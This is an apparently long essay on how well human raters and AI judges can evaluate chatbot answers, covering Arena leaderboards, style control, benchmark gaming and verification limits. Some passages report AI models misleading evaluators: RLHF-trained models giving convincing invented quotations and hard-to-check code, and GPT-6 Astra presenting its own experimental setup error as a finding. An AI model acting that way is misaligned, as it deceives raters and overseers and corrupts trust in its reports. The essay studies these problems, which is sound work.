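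The order of models changes too. According to LMArena's *Studying the Frontier*, which used votes up to December 2025, Grok 4.1 led Claude Opus 4.5 by 5 points overall (1465 to 1460), but Claude led by 105 points on expert prompts (1545 to 1440). Less noise alone could not produce this reversal. Models that reason at length before answering scored a median of 15 points higher on expert prompts than overall, while other models scored 9 points lower. Claude Opus 4.5 was one exception, gaining 85 points without this extra reasoning and about 52 with it.

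LMArena attributes the larger differences to experts' higher standards. That is possible, but the questions changed along with the voters. Claude may have answered expert questions much better than Grok did, in which case ordinary visitors might have noticed too.

LMArena also compared Arena Expert with GDPval and found strong alignment. Five models appeared in both, and nine of the ten pairs among them were in the same order, with GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro swapped. That result uses the version of Claude Opus 4.1 that reasons at length, but LMArena didn't know which version GDPval had used. With the other version, only seven of the ten pairs match. Either way, five models are too few to show that votes on expert-looking prompts can replace an hour of grading by a professional.

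A direct test would be to show verified specialists and other visitors the same answers to Arena's expert questions. If both groups favoured Claude by about 105 points, the questions would explain the reversal. If only the specialists did, their knowledge or priorities would be the better explanation.

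## Task difficulty and answers the rater could not have written

A person can often judge an answer that they could not have produced. In 1874 the economist William Stanley Jevons asked his readers which two numbers multiply to give 8,616,460,799, and doubted that anyone but himself would ever know. They are 89,681 and 96,079. Finding them by hand could take weeks, but anyone can check them with one multiplication.

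Other answers are harder to check than to write. A chatbot can write "no clinical trial has found a benefit" in a second, but a rater would have to search the whole medical literature to confirm it. How well people can judge an answer depends on how hard it is to check and whether they have the knowledge, time and tools to check it, so the difficulty of the task is a poor guide to how well they can judge the result.

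### Four kinds of checking

Suppose a hospital asks two AI systems for a program that draws up nurses' rosters. Such a program is hard to write because the rules about shifts, rest and skills conflict. But a short script can find every double shift in a finished roster, so a ward manager who can't program could still tell which program works. Tests cover only what somebody thought to test, though, so a program could pass them all and still give every weekend shift to the same nurse.

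Raters who don't run any tests are much worse off. Findeis, Weers and colleagues (2025) point out that people who don't understand the code they are rating may judge it by its style (*Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?*).

Raters can't check a legal memo by running a test. For example, two memos might disagree about who owns a freelance musician's recordings when her contract calls her albums "works made for hire", which would make the record label their legal author. The first memo follows the contract and concludes that the label owns them. The second concludes that the musician does, because under US law a contract can make a freelancer's work "made for hire" only if it falls into one of nine listed categories, and sound recordings aren't among them. A copyright lawyer could settle the matter in minutes, but a lay rater will probably find the first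 memo more convincing and is unlikely to look up a rule they don't know exists.

A rater who has the right knowledge still needs time to check a literature review. Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) note in *DeepFact* that verifying one claim in a deep-research report can take hours, and that a report may contain hundreds of claims. At two hours each, checking 200 claims would take ten working weeks. If exactly one of those claims is seriously wrong, a rater who checks ten at random has a 5% chance of picking it.

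Long mathematical proofs present the same problem, but a computer can check a proof if someone writes it in a formal language. In September 2026, OpenAI released a formal proof with its solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about fluid flow. With a formal proof, people only have to confirm that the formal statement expresses the original question, although that can also require expertise.

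Raters cannot check whether a forecast is right when they vote. In *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026), Anson Ho of Epoch AI, an organisation that studies AI progress, forecast whether an AI could rebuild one of Epoch's interactive websites as well as the original by the end of the year. In February, he put the chance at 10%. A rater comparing this with a forecast of 30% could judge only the reasoning behind each.

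The outcome won't settle it either. Suppose the true chance is 30%. The AI will still fail 70% of the time, and the forecast of 10% will then look better. Researchers often score forecasts by the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 or 0. On this measure, the forecaster who says 30% does better by 0.04 on average, but the difference has a standard deviation of 0.18 from one event to the next. Under the same statistical standard as for Arena's votes earlier, it would take about 220 independent events of this kind to show who was better:

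n = (3.24 × 0.183 / 0.04)² ≈ 220

### Accuracy when the truth is known

Researchers can measure raters' accuracy by giving them answers known to be right or wrong. A well-known early result comes from GPQA, a 2023 set of 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that highly skilled people from outside the field picked the right answer out of four only 34% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing, even though they spent over 30 minutes per question on average and could search the web freely. It also reports that people who held or were pursuing a PhD in the field scored 65%, or 74% excluding mistakes they later identified.

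If the outsiders either knew the answer or guessed, they knew only 12% of the answers (0.12 + 0.88 × 0.25 = 0.34). Choosing between the right answer and one wrong one, they would have been correct about 56% of the time, compared with 77% for the experts. These figures are rough because people can rule out some wrong answers without knowing the right one. The question writers chose questions that a web search wouldn't answer, so web access probably helps more with ordinary questions.

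Findeis and colleagues tested pairwise comparison by having GPT-4o mini write two long factual answers to each prompt, then adding errors to one of them by hand. Three non-expert raters called a tie 18% of the time. When they chose, they picked the answer without the added errors 76.8% of the time, or in about 63% of all comparisons. The raters' true accuracy is somewhat uncertain because the unedited answers may have contained GPT-4o mini's own mistakes.

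The *DeepFact* study made the task easier for experts by letting them work in their own field. Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues recruited PhD-level specialists in fields such as public health and control theory. Each proposed six questions in an area where they had published as first author, then picked the three AI-written reports they felt most confident about and checked 40 claims in each. A quarter of all the claims were hidden tests, and the researchers told the experts that full pay depended on passing such tests.

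The experts were right on only 60.8% of the hidden claims. The researchers had inserted an error into four in five of these claims, such as a misattributed source or a conclusion that went beyond the evidence. If the experts accepted all the true claims, they caught 51% of the errors (0.8 × 0.51 + 0.2 = 0.608). An expert who marked every hidden claim as unsupported would have scored 80%. But the experts didn't know what proportion of the claims contained errors, and the researchers had designed the errors to be realistic and hard to spot.

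In each of four rounds, the experts saw a verdict and evidence from a stronger AI agent than in the last, and decided whether its case was better than the existing one. By the end, their accuracy had risen to 90.9%. Some of this gain may come from looking at the same claims again, but plausibly most of it came from the change of task, since evaluating a specific objection is much easier than finding it among hundreds of papers.

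Narrowing the question also helps. In *DEER* (2025), two evaluators with master's-level knowledge judged only whether a cited source supported each of 100 claims, and their kappa was 0.80. Kappa measures agreement rather than accuracy, and a source that supports a claim can still be wrong or out of date.

Checking a solution is generally faster than finding one, but raters can still do it badly. In *An Enigma of Artificial Reason* (2026), 195 people recruited online either solved problems or graded solutions. Solving took the most time, but accuracy was lowest among people grading solutions that reached the right answer by flawed reasoning. Graders did significantly better when the answer and the reasoning were both right or both wrong. As models make fewer outright mistakes, raters will more often compare two correct answers, and those who want to pick the one with sounder reasoning will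 face this difficult kind of grading.

People seem to realise that complex answers are harder to verify. In *On the Influence of Artificial Intelligence on Human Problem-Solving* (2025), a pilot study, 86.4% of participants believed they could verify the result of a simple task, compared with 59.1% for a complex one. Their own accuracy in solving problems, which is different from accuracy in judging answers, fell from 81.0% for geometry to 66.7% for probability and 47.8% for optimisation. But when participants consulted ChatGPT, their belief in its answers stayed high on all the problems and always exceeded their ability to prove those answers correct. Only about 20 people answered each question.

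Many studies leave raters little time to check answers. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) asked everyday users whether an AI's answers to maths questions were correct. It planned 45–50 minutes for 17 answers, or under three minutes each. That may be enough to check a short calculation, but it's far too little for the claims in a research report.

### When the reference answer is wrong

All these accuracy figures depend on the researchers' own answers being right. In *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) found that correct answers are hard to guarantee. They collected 50 unpublished research calculations from specialists in theoretical physics. A typical calculation would take a world expert about a day or less, and experts in neighbouring fields considerably longer.

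The researchers made the answers easy to mark by asking for numbers instead of formulas. One problem asked for the rate at which axions, which are hypothetical particles, turn into light inside a solid. Two correct formulas for this rate could look quite different, so the researchers specified the axion's mass, speed and other quantities, and asked for the rate as a number. A computer can compare two numbers instantly, but someone still had to calculate the reference number.

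GPT-6 Astra, with web access and the ability to run programs, got 49 of the 50 right at an average cost of under $3. Chandra and colleagues at first marked several more of its answers wrong, but when they consulted the specialists, they found subtle errors in the specialists' own solutions. In every such case, Astra's answer matched the corrected solution. Astra failed only on a problem that no model solved, which asks for an equation that would produce a given curve. The researchers acknowledge that the problem's solution involves some play on the wording of the question.

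Reference errors matter more as models improve. Suppose that a share e of the reference answers is wrong, that a model is right on a share a of the questions, and that its wrong answers never happen to match a wrong reference. If the two kinds of error are independent, the model's measured accuracy is a(1 − e). Even a perfect model scores only 1 − e. The share of its "wrong" marks that are really the reference's fault is

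ae / (1 − a(1 − e))

With 5% of reference answers wrong, this gives:

| Model's true accuracy | Measured accuracy | "Wrong" marks on answers that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 47.5% | 5% |
| 80% | 76% | 17% |
| 90% | 85.5% | 31% |
| 98% | 93.1% | 71% |

A few wrong reference answers hardly matter when evaluating a weak model, but they matter more as models improve, because most of a very strong model's apparent mistakes may be correct answers marked against a wrong reference.

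Reference errors can also reverse a ranking if a model makes the same mistakes as the experts. If 10 of 100 reference answers are wrong, a model that gets every question right scores 90. A weaker model that gets 88 of the 90 questions with correct references right, and repeats the experts' mistake on 5 of the other 10, scores 93. The same can happen in a pairwise comparison if the rater relies on a faulty reference or shares its author's misconception.

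Chandra and colleagues found the faulty solutions because Astra gave different answers. If Astra had made the same mistake as the specialist, nobody would have had a reason to recheck the solution. Shared mistakes are less likely when the answer is a long decimal number, since both would need to follow the same faulty method. On a legal or medical question with only two or three possible conclusions, a model and an expert could easily reach the same wrong one. Rechecking only the disagreements would leave these shared errors in place and make the reference answers look more reliable than they are. Researchers can avoid this by also rechecking a random sample of the questions on which the model and the reference agree.

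### Epoch AI's tests on its own work

People can nevertheless notice faults that benchmarks miss. Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, *The Epoch Brief*, 2026). Hong, Burnham and Bye reported in *We tried to automate Epoch* (October 2026) that the two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, each met 65% of the requirements on average. That still counted as failure, because Epoch would have rejected or revised the same work from an employee.

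*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) reported on those two newer models and four others. None of the six met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, not even the two that lead Epoch's index of benchmark results.

The graders found faults that an ordinary voter could easily have missed, largely because they knew the work. When Ho had Claude Code rebuild Epoch's website for an economic model with over forty parameters, the result worked and looked impressive. But when he compared it with the original, he found that many of the new version's predictions were far off. Someone who had never seen the original would have had little reason to doubt the graphs.

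In another task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models and set the output limit too low for them to finish their answers, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. Astra then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. A rater would need to know how the experiment was set up to notice the mistake, because the conclusion alone could look like an interesting result.

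The graders also had a written list of requirements, so they checked the work against a standard instead of saying which version they liked. For a graphic, they could compare Fable 5.1's cluttered chart with a simple one by an Epoch designer. Evaluators for the Remote Labor Index, a test on freelance projects such as architecture and video, similarly compare each AI deliverable with one made by a paid professional. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Claude Fable 5's work was at least as good as the professional's on 15.8% of projects, compared with 8.3% for Opus 4.8.

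Epoch's results are good evidence that people who know the work can find serious faults even in the output of models that lead the benchmarks. They don't show that such people can tell the leading models apart, since the top two scored the same in October. They are also weaker evidence about raters less capable than the model, because Epoch's staff could do these tasks better than the models. Hong and colleagues removed a basic chart-making task after Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try. Two models that meet every requirement on a list both score 100%, even if one does much better work.

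### When a weaker rater can still judge

Whether a rater can judge a stronger model depends mainly on how often the rater can spot its mistakes. Suppose one of two answers has a serious flaw. The rater notices the flaw with probability d and wrongly sees such a flaw in the sound answer with probability f. If the rater sees a flaw in only one answer, they pick the other, and otherwise they guess. Assuming that the two judgements are independent, the chance of picking the sound answer is

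½ + (d − f) / 2

This formula doesn't include the rater's ability to write either answer. A hospital manager with a good test script could have a d near 1 for programs far too hard for them to write. An expert who catches 51% of errors, as in *DeepFact*, and never raises a false alarm would be right about 76% of the time.

Better models can make d smaller, since their remaining mistakes are often less obvious. On one TheoPhysEval problem about a four-dimensional spacetime, Gemini 3.8 Flash used formulas that are valid only in five dimensions, which a specialist would probably notice at once. Claude Opus 5.5 made subtler mistakes. On another problem, it used the starting data from a relevant paper instead of the data given in the question. A patient rater who couldn't do the physics could still catch this by comparing the solution with the question line by line, but a quick reader would probably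 miss it.

The formula also assumes that raters guess when they see no difference in quality. In practice they may choose the more polished or confident answer, and developers who train models on people's votes can teach the models to convince raters. The right-hand column below gives the results if raters who miss the flaw choose the flawed answer 80% of the time because it reads better. Both columns assume no false alarms.

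| Chance of spotting the flaw | Right choice if others guess | Right choice if others favour the flawed answer |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 90% | 84% |
| 50% | 75% | 60% |
| 20% | 60% | 36% |

When raters lean this strongly towards the flawed answer, it wins a majority if fewer than 37.5% of them notice the flaw, however many people vote.

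## Style, length and confidence as substitutes for quality

A rater who can't check the content of an answer, or doesn't take the time, can still judge it by its length, its layout and how confident it sounds. This is reasonable with human writing, because a person who writes three detailed pages with sources has usually done more work than someone who writes two lines. But a chatbot can easily produce length, headings and a confident tone whether or not the content is right, so these features are weaker evidence of quality in its answers.

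In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji asked crowd workers, experts and LLM judges to rate deliberately flawed answers. These evaluators rated answers with factual errors higher than answers that were too short or contained grammatical mistakes. Factual errors are harder to notice than brevity or bad grammar, because spotting them takes knowledge or a search.

### Liking a clear answer and being misled by it

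Suppose a man asks two AI systems how to bleed a radiator. Both give the same correct steps, one in a long paragraph and the other in a numbered list. If he picks the list because he can follow it while he works, he has made no mistake, since layout is part of what makes instructions useful.

Now suppose the paragraph says to turn the heating off first but the list doesn't, so he may get sprayed with hot water if he follows the list. If he still picks the list because it is easy to follow, its layout has misled him. He would change his mind if somebody pointed out the missing step.

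Both votes appear in the data as wins for the numbered list. A leaderboard that gives credit for formatting therefore measures partly what users value and partly how often they miss mistakes. Arena's main style correction removes some of each influence.

### How style control works

The team behind Arena introduced style control in August 2024. As LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) explains, the method measures four features of each answer: its length in tokens and its numbers of headers, lists and bold passages. For each feature, it then calculates the relative difference between the two answers in a battle:

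z = (amount in A − amount in B) / (amount in A + amount in B)

A gap of 20 tokens gives a difference of 0.02 on this measure when the answers are 520 and 500 tokens long, but 0.33 when they are 40 and 20 tokens long. LMSYS then normalises the differences, presumably by dividing each by its standard deviation, so that the four effects are comparable.

These differences enter the Bradley–Terry formula as extra terms beside the models' scores, written here as β:

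P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(β_A − β_B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄))

The fitting procedure finds the scores β and the style effects γ that together make the observed votes most probable. It can separate the two because the difference in length between two models' answers varies from battle to battle. If A beats B more often in battles where A's answer is unusually long, the procedure attributes the extra wins to length. It estimates one length effect for all models, and each model's β is its score with that effect removed.

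| Feature | Effect, all four included | Effect, formatting only | Effect, length only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.249 | – | 0.267 |
| Lists | 0.031 | 0.111 | – |
| Headers | 0.024 | 0.044 | – |
| Bold passages | 0.019 | 0.056 | – |

If the unit is one standard deviation, an answer longer by that amount beats one from an equally strong model about 56% of the time. This advantage equals about 43 points on Arena's scale, compared with about 5 for lists. Lists seem to matter more when the analysis leaves out length, because longer answers tend to contain more lists.

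A 43-point advantage from length is larger than the 34 points that separated Arena's top fifteen models in November 2026, although the effect of length may have changed since 2024. Length matters most when raters can't see real differences in quality. Suppose the shorter of two answers has better content. If raters check the content and this adds 1.0 to the shorter answer's log-odds of winning, it wins 68% of votes despite its length. If raters barely notice the better content and it adds only 0.1, the longer answer wins 54%.

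Style control changed the ranks of several models in 2024:

| Model | Rank on all prompts | Rank on hard prompts |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o (latest) | 1 → 1 | 1 → 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 → 4 | 2 → 1 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 → 6 | 4 → 3 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 → 11 | 4 → 11 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 → 10 | 14 → 7 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 → 18 | 5 → 13 |

The small models GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini had shared sixth place with much larger models, but fell behind them when LMSYS corrected for length and formatting. Claude 3 Opus rose to 14th when LMSYS corrected only for length and to 8th when it corrected only for formatting, so its plain layout had probably lost it votes. LMSYS wrote that Llama 3.1 405B also rose substantially, but the model's overall rank didn't change.

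Arena and a rival have since used the same method to correct for other influences. The leaderboard described in Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) also corrects for how long an answer takes to load. In May 2026, Arena found that when an ordinary chat turned into a battle, a model had an advantage if a model from the same company had written the earlier answers. Arena added a term to correct for this.

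### Tone and emojis

In April 2025, LMArena extended the correction to tone. In *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, its researchers used Gemini 2.0 Flash to sort answers into five tones, from very negative to very positive. They added these to the regression, along with the number of emojis.

Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time. These win rates don't isolate the effect of tone, because LMArena had noticed that newer models were more expressive, and newer models are usually better. In the regression, which accounts for the model, the effect was 0.029 for a very positive tone, −0.026 for a neutral tone and 0.238 for length. The effect of emojis was slightly negative (−0.004), so voters apparently liked a cheerful tone but not emojis.

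Grok 3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick fell in the ranking after this correction, while Claude 3.7 rose. Very negative answers unexpectedly beat neutral ones 54% of the time. Arena suggests this was because some users had asked the chatbot to insult them.

Correcting for tone doesn't identify false claims made in that tone. LMArena's own example of a very positive answer names James Dean as the actor who owned a Doberman called Kirk, and adds emojis, anecdotes and three sources. It attributes one source, the biography *James Dean: Little Boy Lost*, to William Warren, but Joe Hyams wrote it. The right answer is probably William Shatner, who played Captain Kirk in *Star Trek* and kept Dobermans.

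### When style and quality go together

Style control can remove some of the effect of quality along with the effect of style. LMSYS acknowledges that length may correlate with quality, and gives the example of a reasoning question where explaining each step makes an answer both longer and better. If voters prefer such answers because they contain more correct steps, the regression still attributes part of that preference to length. If half of the length effect reflects better content, a model whose answers are one standard deviation longer than its opponents' loses 43 points when it should lose about 22.

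The correction also removes some reasonable preferences, such as wanting numbered steps when bleeding a radiator. It applies one average effect to everyone, although Fradkin and colleagues estimated that 42% of Arena visitors prefer answers without tables. The effects of style also vary between kinds of question. In August 2025, Arena stopped applying style control by default to its leaderboard for answers with web search because style had different effects there.

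Style control can also remove too little, because its four features don't include a confident tone, an invented statistic or a reference to a book that the chatbot hasn't used. If a wrong answer beats a correct one of the same length and layout, style control leaves the result unchanged. The corrected score therefore measures how much voters like a model's answers after adjusting for a few visible features. It is closer to a model's "intrinsic ability", as LMSYS describes it, only to the extent that voters can recognise ability.

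Researchers could separate these effects better with an experiment than with a regression. They could present the same content at different lengths or in different layouts and assign the versions to voters at random. In 2024, LMSYS said it hoped to run such experiments.

### Surge AI's audit of 500 votes

Surge AI argues that no correction can fix Arena's votes, because voters skim the answers and pick whichever looks more impressive. It examined 500 votes, disagreed with 52% of them, and published two examples.

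In one example, a user asked about a line from *The Wizard of Oz*. The losing answer correctly placed it at Dorothy's arrival in Oz, while the winning answer placed it at her first sight of the Emerald City. In the other example, the winning answer claimed that a 9-inch round cake pan is the same size as a 9-by-13-inch rectangular one. The round pan has an area of about 64 square inches and the rectangular one 117, so a cook who used the round pan for a recipe meant for the rectangular one would have nearly twice as much batter as needed.

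Voters do sometimes choose wrong answers that they could have checked in a minute. But two examples can't show how often this happens, and the 52% figure is hard to interpret. Surge doesn't explain how it selected the 500 votes, how it counted ties, who judged the votes, whether the judges knew how the visitor had voted, or how often the judges agreed with each other.

Surge labels the result "52% Wrong", which treats every disagreement with its judges as the voter's error. If the votes were a random sample of decisive votes, and Surge's judges were always right, Arena's voters would be no better than a coin toss. A sample of 500 is large enough, since that many randomly chosen votes would give a standard error of about 2 percentage points. But the sample may have contained many close pairs, on which even experts often disagree, or many votes that had looked suspicious. In the 2024 expert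 check, voters agreed with graduate students far more often, although the pairs were easier to judge.

Surge also has a commercial interest in the result, because it competes with Arena by selling judgements from paid raters. Its criticism may still be right, but this interest is a good reason to want the missing details.

Arena argues that evaluations should reflect the experience of everyday users, "not just expert opinion". Surge says Arena has no quality control, but since September 2025 Arena has removed votes from people whose voting patterns are statistically abnormal. This should catch people who click at random, but probably not the cook with the cake pan, who may have sincerely believed the more confident answer.

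Arena partly agrees with its critics about factual errors. It now acknowledges that votes may not always reflect factual accuracy because checking claims is slow, and it offers an optional ranking that combines votes with fact-checks.

### The Llama 4 model made for Arena

Developers who know what voters like can build it into a model. In April 2025, Meta released Llama 4 Maverick and advertised a score that put it second on Arena. A different version, Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental, which Meta had tuned for conversation, had earned that score. The downloadable version later ranked 32nd, according to Tech Edition's *Meta's plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*.

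LMArena then published more than 2,000 of the experimental version's battles. The Decoder (2025) reported that this version's answers were consistently longer and more heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons. LMArena wrote in a statement, reproduced by the software developer Simon Willison (2025), that Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". LMArena also changed its policies.

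Meta replied that it experimented with many versions and that this one was optimised for chat. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out that Arena's rules didn't specifically forbid customised versions and that Meta had labelled the model "Experimental". But Meta had not made it clear that the score came from a version people couldn't download.

The fall from second to 32nd place shows how much tuning for conversation can affect a model's rank, but not that voters were misled to the same extent. Meta has not published a full account of how the versions differed, and some of the experimental version's extra detail may have been useful. To find out how often that version won with wrong answers, someone would have to check its answers in the released battles.

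### Picking the best of many variants

A company can also raise its score by testing many variants of a model on Arena and releasing the one that scores highest. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) studied data on 2 million battles and found that Meta had tested 27 private variants before the release of Llama 4, and Google had tested 10 between January and March 2025. Eight of the study's 13 authors worked at Cohere, whose models compete on Arena, and the paper discloses that some of the authors had submitted models.

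Testing several variants and reporting only the highest score raises the reported score even if all the variants are equally good. Each measured score is the true score plus random error, and the highest score is usually one that random error has raised. A single variant has a 16% chance of scoring more than one standard error too high. With ten variants, the chance that at least one does is 82%, and the highest score is on average 1.54 standard errors above the true score.

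The standard error of a model's Arena score depends on the number of votes. After 1,000 votes against equally strong opponents, with no ties, the model's win rate has a standard error of 1.6 percentage points. Near an even split, one percentage point corresponds to about 7 points on Arena's scale, so the score has a standard error of about 11 points.

| Equal variants tested | Average excess of the best, in standard errors | With 1,000 votes each | With 3,000 votes each |
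|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 6 points | 4 points |
| 10 | 1.54 | 17 points | 10 points |
| 27 | 2.00 | 22 points | 13 points |
| 50 | 2.25 | 25 points | 14 points |

Singh and colleagues also submitted the same small vision model to Arena twice under different names. The two copies scored 1069 and 1052, with four other models between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points, so the 17-point difference is ordinary noise.

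LMArena argues in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the two scores are statistically indistinguishable. That is correct, but Singh and colleagues submitted identical copies to show that a company can benefit from noise. Cohere would have gained 17 points over the lower score by publishing only the higher one.

The two sides also disagree about the size of the gain. The paper puts the simulated gain at about 100 points from ten variants in one passage and about 50 points from 20 variants in another. LMArena objects that these figures depend on how widely the researchers chose to spread the simulated variants' scores. LMArena calculates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. This is close to the 14 points in the table above, which would be a little lower if it allowed for ties.

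The gain from luck also shrinks as new votes arrive. If a variant's score was 14 points too high after 3,000 votes, it will be about 7 points too high after 3,000 more, and about 1.4 points too high after 27,000 more. In September 2025, Arena began to mark the scores of models tested anonymously before release as "preliminary" until the models have enough new votes. But a company usually announces its score at launch, and even 11 points can move a model several places near the top of the ranking.

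LMArena denies favouritism. It says that its policy, published in March 2024, lets any company test as many variants as Arena has room for, and that larger companies test more because they develop more models. Singh and colleagues found no private variants from academic laboratories and suspect that only some providers knew they could test privately. They asked Arena to limit private variants, for example to three at a time per company, and to publish every score. LMArena promised to clarify its rules but defended its policy of publishing results only for publicly available models.

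LMArena argues that any substantial gain must come from a better model, and that helping companies find their best model is a good thing. Fresh votes remove the effect of luck, but not the effect of style. Suppose that ten variants differ in accuracy and style, and that each quality independently shifts their scores with a standard deviation of 15 points. The scores then have a standard deviation of about 21 points, so the most popular variant is, on average, about 33 points above the mean. New voters with the same tastes would confirm that full lead, even though half of it, on average, comes from style.

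Singh and colleagues also submitted two versions of a larger vision model, both of which had done well in Cohere's own tests. The versions scored 1097 and 1059, a difference of about 2.2 standard errors, so voters probably preferred the higher-scoring one. The scores can't show whether voters had good reasons for that preference.

### Training on Arena's data

Companies also receive the prompts that Arena's visitors send to their models, and can use them to prepare for future battles. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI received 20.4% of all Arena data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7%. LMArena took the paper to claim that open models accounted for 8.8% of battles, and replied that the correct figure was 40.9%. Much of this dispute is about definitions, since the published paper lists fully open-source models, at 8.9%, separately from open-weight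 ones, and the two groups together come to 38.6%.

Past prompts are useful because users repeat themselves. In Cohere's data, 7.3% of the prompts from December 2024 appeared again word for word in January 2025.

To test how much a company could gain from Arena data, Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a 7-billion-parameter model, varying the share of Arena data in the training set. They compared each copy with Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult Arena prompts, using GPT-4o as the judge. They also tested the copies on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge.

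| Share of Arena data in training | Win rate on ArenaHard | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The model's win rate on ArenaHard rose by 112%, while its MMLU score fell slightly. Singh and colleagues take this as a sign that the training prepared the model for Arena without making it better in general. LMArena replies that ArenaHard uses an LLM judge instead of human votes, so the result can't show a 112% gain on Arena itself.

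That objection is fair, and MMLU is a poor test of the alternative. Brief training on conversations would teach a model little biology or law, but it could make its explanations clearer. The experiment shows that Arena data helps a model answer Arena-like prompts in a way that GPT-4o prefers, but it doesn't show how much of the gain came from style and how much from better content.

### Training on human approval

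If raters reward answers that look right, training on their judgements could teach a model to produce answers that look right, whether or not they are. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, using two small models that are now long out of date. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, usually means training a model to score well with a reward model.

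In the reading task, a model answered a question about a long passage by choosing one of two options and arguing for it. The researchers trained one version with a reward model based on Arena votes and another with a reward model based on people's judgements of such arguments. In the programming task, they rewarded each program for passing its two easiest tests, because a pilot study had shown that people mostly check programs with a few simple tests.

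People then judged answers from before and after the training, one at a time rather than in pairs. For the reading task, 35 people recruited through Upwork had three minutes per question, although the passages would take about 15 minutes to read in full. For the programming task, ten students had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests. The researchers paid more for correct judgements.

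| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Raters' error rate | Wrong answers that raters accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, Arena votes | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Reading, judgements of arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming, two easy tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

People approved of more answers after training, but the models had barely become more accurate. The last column covers only questions the model got wrong both before and after training, so harder questions can't explain the increase. Raters hadn't become lazier either. They used the full three minutes on reading-comprehension questions both times, and spent slightly longer on programs after training (558 seconds, up from 540).

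After training, the wrong answers were harder to catch. Earlier arguments might begin by defending one option and end by defending the other. Later ones were more consistent, and their invented quotations and statistics were more convincing. Some faulty programs passed every test that a rater wrote. In one case, the program written after training passed only 26.8% of the full set of tests, compared with 58.3% for the one written before, but its tangled code made the error harder to find.

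Researchers often cited these results as evidence that ordinary training on human feedback makes models misleading. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the study's code and found that the training was far from ordinary. In the reading task, the program cut each passage off so early that 86–88% of questions could not be answered from the remaining text. The model could therefore rarely determine the right answer from the text, and the reward models, which were not given the passage at all, could not assess whether its answer was correct. In each repeated run, the trained model chose a single option, either A or B, about 98% of the time.

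Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training with the reward model based on Arena votes. This time they trained a newer model, Llama 3.1, asked it to reason before answering, and gave the full passage to both it and the reward model. Llama 3.1's accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, while accuracy in the original setup had stayed near 50%. When they kept the other changes but again cut the passages short and hid them from the reward model, accuracy stayed close to chance. The missing text therefore explains most of the difference.

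Wen and colleagues replied that they limited the information deliberately, because people in real evaluations can't check long texts either. This is a reasonable defence of limiting what the reward model saw, since that put it in much the same position as a voter who hasn't read the lease or medical literature behind an answer. The defence is weaker for the model being trained, because a model that can find the right answer can win approval honestly by giving it. In the corrected experiment, the model mostly did so.

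The challenge is also limited, because Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the part with human raters and retrained only one of the three models. They accept that training on human feedback can in principle reward misleading people. The raters in the original study did accept more wrong answers, so that study is still evidence of what can happen when neither the model nor the reward has access to the truth, though it is poor evidence of how often this happens in normal training.

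The programming result is harder to assess. The program cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited solutions to 384 tokens, which may have led the model to write the dense code that raters found hard to read. Chandna and colleagues doubt that these limits account for most of the effect, but nobody in either study retrained the programming model without them.

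## Ways to make judgements more reliable

Raters choose the worse answer for several reasons, and no single remedy deals with all of them.

| Fault | Remedy | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Random mistakes | Several raters for each pair, with a majority vote | More paid time per pair |
| Favouring one position or the longer answer | Judging the pair again with the order or length reversed | At least twice as many judgements |
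| Missing knowledge | Fact-checking tools, AI critiques or debates between AI systems | Extra time, and a risk that raters trust the help too much |
| Different priorities | A rubric, which is a written list of criteria | Expert time to write it, and blind spots where its author forgot something |

If ten more people compare the two lease summaries, their votes will average out careless mistakes. But the votes won't reveal the missing rent clause unless somebody reads the lease.

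Position bias is the easiest to deal with. With human raters, researchers can shuffle the answers so that a preference for the left side helps each model equally often. With an LLM judge, they can run every comparison in both orders and count a changed verdict as a tie.

The order of the answers affects LLM judges more on hard questions. Norman and colleagues tested 16 LLM judges on both MT-bench and JudgeBench, a set of 350 pairs in which one answer is objectively correct. Swapping the answers changed the typical judge's verdict on 9% of MT-bench pairs and 17% of JudgeBench pairs. For GPT-4o mini, the figure rose from 13% to 38%. Evaluators can use swapping to find unstable verdicts, but not to determine which answer is right.

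### Rubrics and comparisons

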